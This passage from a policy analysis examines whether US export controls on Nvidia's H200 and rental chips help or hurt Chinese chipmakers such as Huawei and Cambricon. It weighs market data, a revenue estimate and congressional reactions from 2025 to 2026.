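Chinese developers have been slow to leave Nvidia's CUDA platform, and some have moved only when they had to. Moonshot trained on rented Nvidia chips. After the November 2026 rule threatened that supply, it planned to ask Chinese chipmakers about using their processors, which fits Huang's argument.

Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge, agrees with Huang about how the dependence works. In a passage that Brookings quotes, he writes that large H200 purchases "could slow adoption of domestic alternatives" and give Chinese developers less reason to adapt their software to local hardware. He is explaining why Beijing would refuse the chips, since officials are less likely to let H200s in if they would tie Chinese companies to Nvidia.

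Jeff Smith of the Heritage Foundation, who wants tighter controls, thinks Beijing needs Nvidia's chips only until domestic supply improves. If he is right, China would use H200s to get through its shortage and then stop buying them. Switching would be difficult because companies would have code written for Nvidia's chips and engineers used to working with them, but Huawei is reducing that difficulty by making its newer chips easier to program for people who know CUDA.

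Licensed sales keep developers on CUDA, but so do smuggled, rented and workstation chips, which run the same software. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in leading Chinese open-weight models suggesting that developers had trained them on Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from China.

Renting chips to Chinese customers suited the aim of keeping China dependent better than licensing H200 sales did. An operator in Malaysia can cut off a remote customer in a day, whereas the United States cannot recover an H200 once it is in Beijing. The November rule nevertheless closed most of the rental channel.

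### Is it worth the computing power?

The Institute for Progress estimates that unrestricted H200 sales would eliminate most of the United States' computing advantage over China. The chips that BIS had licensed by May 2026 would have increased China's estimated total computing power by about a fifth if they had all arrived.

Opponents of sales think this computing power matters more than the sales Huawei would lose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in July 2026 that "we should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China", EconoTimes reports. Anthropic competes with Chinese AI developers, so it gains if they run short of chips, just as Nvidia gains from selling to them. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House China committee, also objects. After hearing from Huang and Nvidia's general counsel, he accused the company of "a pattern of disregard for national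 security" that had endangered America's lead in AI, according to KIOS.

Much of the disagreement is about how soon AI will have major effects. Brookings cites the analyst Timothy B. Lee, who wrote that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule seemed designed for a world in which transformative AI arrives within three to five years. If that happens, extra computing power for China in 2027 could matter a great deal, and a weaker Huawei in 2032 would do little to make up for it. If AI spreads through the economy slowly, as Brookings thinks Chinese officials expect, long-term market share matters more.

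### The $77 billion estimate

Supporters of sales also point to the revenue that American companies lose. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that wants controls kept to a minimum, estimated the cost of a complete break with China in *Decoupling Risks* (Long, 2025). China bought $151 billion of chips in 2024, and American firms supplied 50.7 per cent of them, or about $77 billion. Long assumes that American firms would lose all of this revenue in the first year. Because the industry spends 17.7 per cent of revenue on research, Long calculates that research spending would fall by about $14 billion, or 24 per cent.

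The $77 billion covers every kind of semiconductor, including memory and the simple chips in cars and appliances. Logic chips, the category that includes AI accelerators, account for $26 billion of that. Long says the scenario is hypothetical and actual American controls are much narrower, so the estimate is not the cost of keeping the H200 out of China.

The model divides the lost sales among other countries according to their shares of the world market in 2022. Chinese firms gain only $9 billion, compared with $21 billion for South Korean firms. Taken at face value, this result undermines Huang's claim, because most of the lost sales would go to America's allies.

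However, the method is unsuitable for AI chips. It assigns $6.8 billion of the lost logic sales to European firms and $3.8 billion to Chinese firms, although no European company makes a serious rival to the H200. It also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, but that rule stops TSMC from making equivalent chips for China. Chinese chipmakers would probably gain a much larger share of lost AI chip sales than they do in Long's model.

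The model also assumes that American companies do not sell the chips to anyone else, though Nvidia can, at least for now. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies forecast that the rental rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the rule would not affect total revenue because of unmet demand for its newest chips. If she is right, the controls do not currently reduce Nvidia's research budget, but they would if demand outside China weakened.

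### April 2025, when Washington blocked the H20

If Huang's argument is correct, Chinese chipmakers should do better when Nvidia's supply shrinks and worse when it grows. The supply rules changed five times between April 2025 and November 2026. These changes give some evidence, but other events also affected the results each time.

According to Brookings, the H20 earned Nvidia between $12 billion and $15 billion in 2024, and the company wrote off $5.5 billion after the Commerce Department required licences for the chip. Cambricon seemed to benefit, reporting revenue of 2.88 billion yuan for the first half of 2025, up from 65 million a year earlier.

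But Cambricon had already earned 1.11 billion yuan of that in the first quarter, before the block. Demand had risen sharply in January, when DeepSeek's models succeeded and Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent rushed to buy chips to run them. Cambricon's revenue grew another 59 per cent in the second quarter, to 1.77 billion yuan. The H20 block may explain part of the second-quarter growth, but it cannot explain the first-quarter jump.

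Huawei shipped more than 300,000 accelerators in the same half-year. Moore Threads had revenue of about 790 million yuan in the first nine months of 2025, compared with 438 million in all of 2024. Both companies were also growing before April.

### Two reversals that brought few chips

Washington said in July 2025 that it would license the H20 again. By Huang's argument, this should have hurt domestic chipmakers. Cambricon's revenue did stop growing in the third quarter, at 1.73 billion yuan, but its share price had roughly doubled in August. That rise followed its half-year results and came while Chinese technology shares were rising generally and Beijing was telling companies not to buy the H20. Brookings reports that Nvidia sold no H20s after the reversal, so the episode cannot show how renewed sales would have affected domestic chipmakers.

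The H200 announcement in December had a similarly small effect. Moore Threads' newly listed shares kept rising for several days. By August 2026 they were more than a third below their peak, but excitement around a new listing often fades, and hardly any H200s had arrived by July.

Domestic chipmakers' sales grew throughout this period. Moore Threads' revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was 155 per cent higher than a year earlier. Cambricon held 5 per cent of the market measured by IDC in the first half of 2026, or about 100,000 accelerators. Huawei's shipments rose to 572,000. Beijing had told companies to hold off buying the H200, so these results show only that an American licence on its own did little harm to domestic makers.

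### July 2026, when H200s began to arrive

Beijing's limited approvals are the best test, because Nvidia's chips reached customers. Nvidia's licensed sales to China in the quarter to 25 October were equivalent to roughly 96,000 H200s. That is more than 40 per cent of the computing power Huawei would produce in an average quarter of 2026, based on Epoch AI's forecast.

Chinese chipmakers showed no sign of losing orders. Huawei could not meet demand and was reportedly raising its prices, while SMIC's factories were nearly full and its profit more than doubled.

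This is expected given the shortage, but it is not a clean test either. Chinese companies' use of AI models grew several-fold in a few months, and most of SMIC's output is not AI chips. H200s at this volume could not have taken orders from Huawei unless demand had slowed first. The episode also lasted only about four months, which is too short for a customer to redesign a data centre around different chips.

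### November 2026, when renting became harder

The rental rule produced the most direct evidence that Nvidia and domestic chips compete for the same money. Within weeks of the rule, Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance began moving part of their 2027 Nvidia budgets to domestic suppliers. Two people told Reuters, in a report carried by The Straits Times, that if Tencent lost all access to Nvidia, most of its Nvidia spending would go to domestic chips.

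The same sources describe where the money is likely to go:

| Buyer | Domestic suppliers likely to gain |
|---|---|
| Tencent | Enflame, a chipmaker that Tencent backs; Huawei, still its largest domestic supplier |
| Alibaba | T-Head, its own chip unit |
| ByteDance | Its own chips, plus Huawei and Cambricon |

Much of the money would therefore stay with the buyers or go to companies they own or back. Cambricon and Huawei would also gain, but the sources do not mention Moore Threads or MetaX. Investors in those two companies cannot assume that the companies would get more orders if Tencent spent less on Nvidia chips.

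The companies had not decided how much to move because they were waiting to see how strictly BIS would enforce the rule. Domestic chipmakers may also be unable to fill the orders. Jefferies' estimate of Nvidia's lost sales is the equivalent of 310 billion to 440 billion yuan, about the same as the 2026 forecast for the whole Chinese AI chip market. Chinese cloud companies' total AI investment will probably slow, so some of the spending that Washington stops will not reach Huawei or its rivals. This weakens Huang's case in the short term.

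Domestic chipmakers grew over the five changes, whether Washington tightened or loosened its rules. Demand, Beijing's refusals and factory capacity account for more of their sales than American licences do. Huang's argument best fits the November 2026 change, but that change was also the most likely to slow Chinese AI development.

### Bargaining between Trump and Xi

Washington's decisions on chip sales do not depend only on who is right about Huawei, because the sales can also be a concession in trade talks. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* reports that Trump allowed H200 sales after a 2025 meeting with Chinese President Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang.

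Later meetings went differently. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said chip controls were not a major topic when Trump met Xi in May 2026. BIS then published the rental rule three days before another meeting, due on 19 November during the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. Chinese officials had warned against further limits the week before. After the rule appeared, China's commerce ministry promised unspecified countermeasures, The Vanguard USA reports.

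The rule took effect on the day the two presidents were due to meet. It was still in force in early December, but the February deadline for existing operators leaves room for a deal, because BIS could license the largest data centres without withdrawing the rule. Trump could also offer Blackwell chips, which Nvidia has asked to sell in China. The administration could make either concession on its own.

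### What Huang told Congress

Huang's testimony in December was less sweeping than his earlier attacks on the controls. In May 2025 he had complained that China's $50 billion AI market was effectively closed to American companies. On 1 December he still argued for selling but told House members "that does not mean every sale should be permitted", according to Associated Press' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang Tells House Panel* (2026). Two days later he told the Senate Banking Committee that the government sets policy and Nvidia's responsibility is to "comply fully", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026).

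He also admitted publicly for the first time that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, contrasted this with his earlier assurances that there was no evidence of diversion. WKYU's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) adds that the Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas in its smuggling investigations. A person familiar with the matter said investigators do not regard the company as a target.

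This makes Huang, who had been the most influential advocate for H200 sales, a less effective one, but it doesn't affect whether those sales would weaken Huawei. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, said remote access and third-country intermediaries were problems alongside smuggling, and that if advanced chips are going to China, "that door must be slammed shut" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

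Huang still has the president's support. Trump called him twice during the 11 days when he was not chief executive, and Vice President JD Vance assured Nvidia's board that his return would not endanger national security. During the Senate hearing, Trump defended him online, writing that the country had "almost had a complete Market Collapse" a few weeks earlier. Nvidia is worth so much to American investors that Trump has a reason to avoid rules that hurt it, regardless of how they affect Huawei.

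### Hearings and bills

The Senate committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Lutnick's department issued the H200 licences, so senators can ask him how BIS approved buyers such as New Matrix. WXXI News reports that Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, wants to know whether the export controls have loopholes and whether national security was "for sale".

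Several bills would make the export controls harder to loosen. Neither the Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, nor the Foreign Affairs Committee's bill on chip exports had become law by early December. Unpassed bills lapse when a new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them unless they can attach them to a bill that passes first, such as the annual defence act.

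Democrats would then control Congress, and Meeks and Warren would probably lead the committees that oversee export controls. Both have attacked the H200 policy, and many Republicans also want tighter rules. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told senators in June that controls on chipmaking equipment were crucial to America's lead, according to the Associated Press. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent sees no need for more limits on older Nvidia chips.

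Trump could veto a bill that restricts his power to approve sales, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override him. The committee passed the chip export bill 42 to 2, far more than two-thirds, but members who support a bill in committee may not vote on the floor to override a president of their own party. Until a bill becomes law, BIS can license the H200 or a stronger chip without asking Congress.
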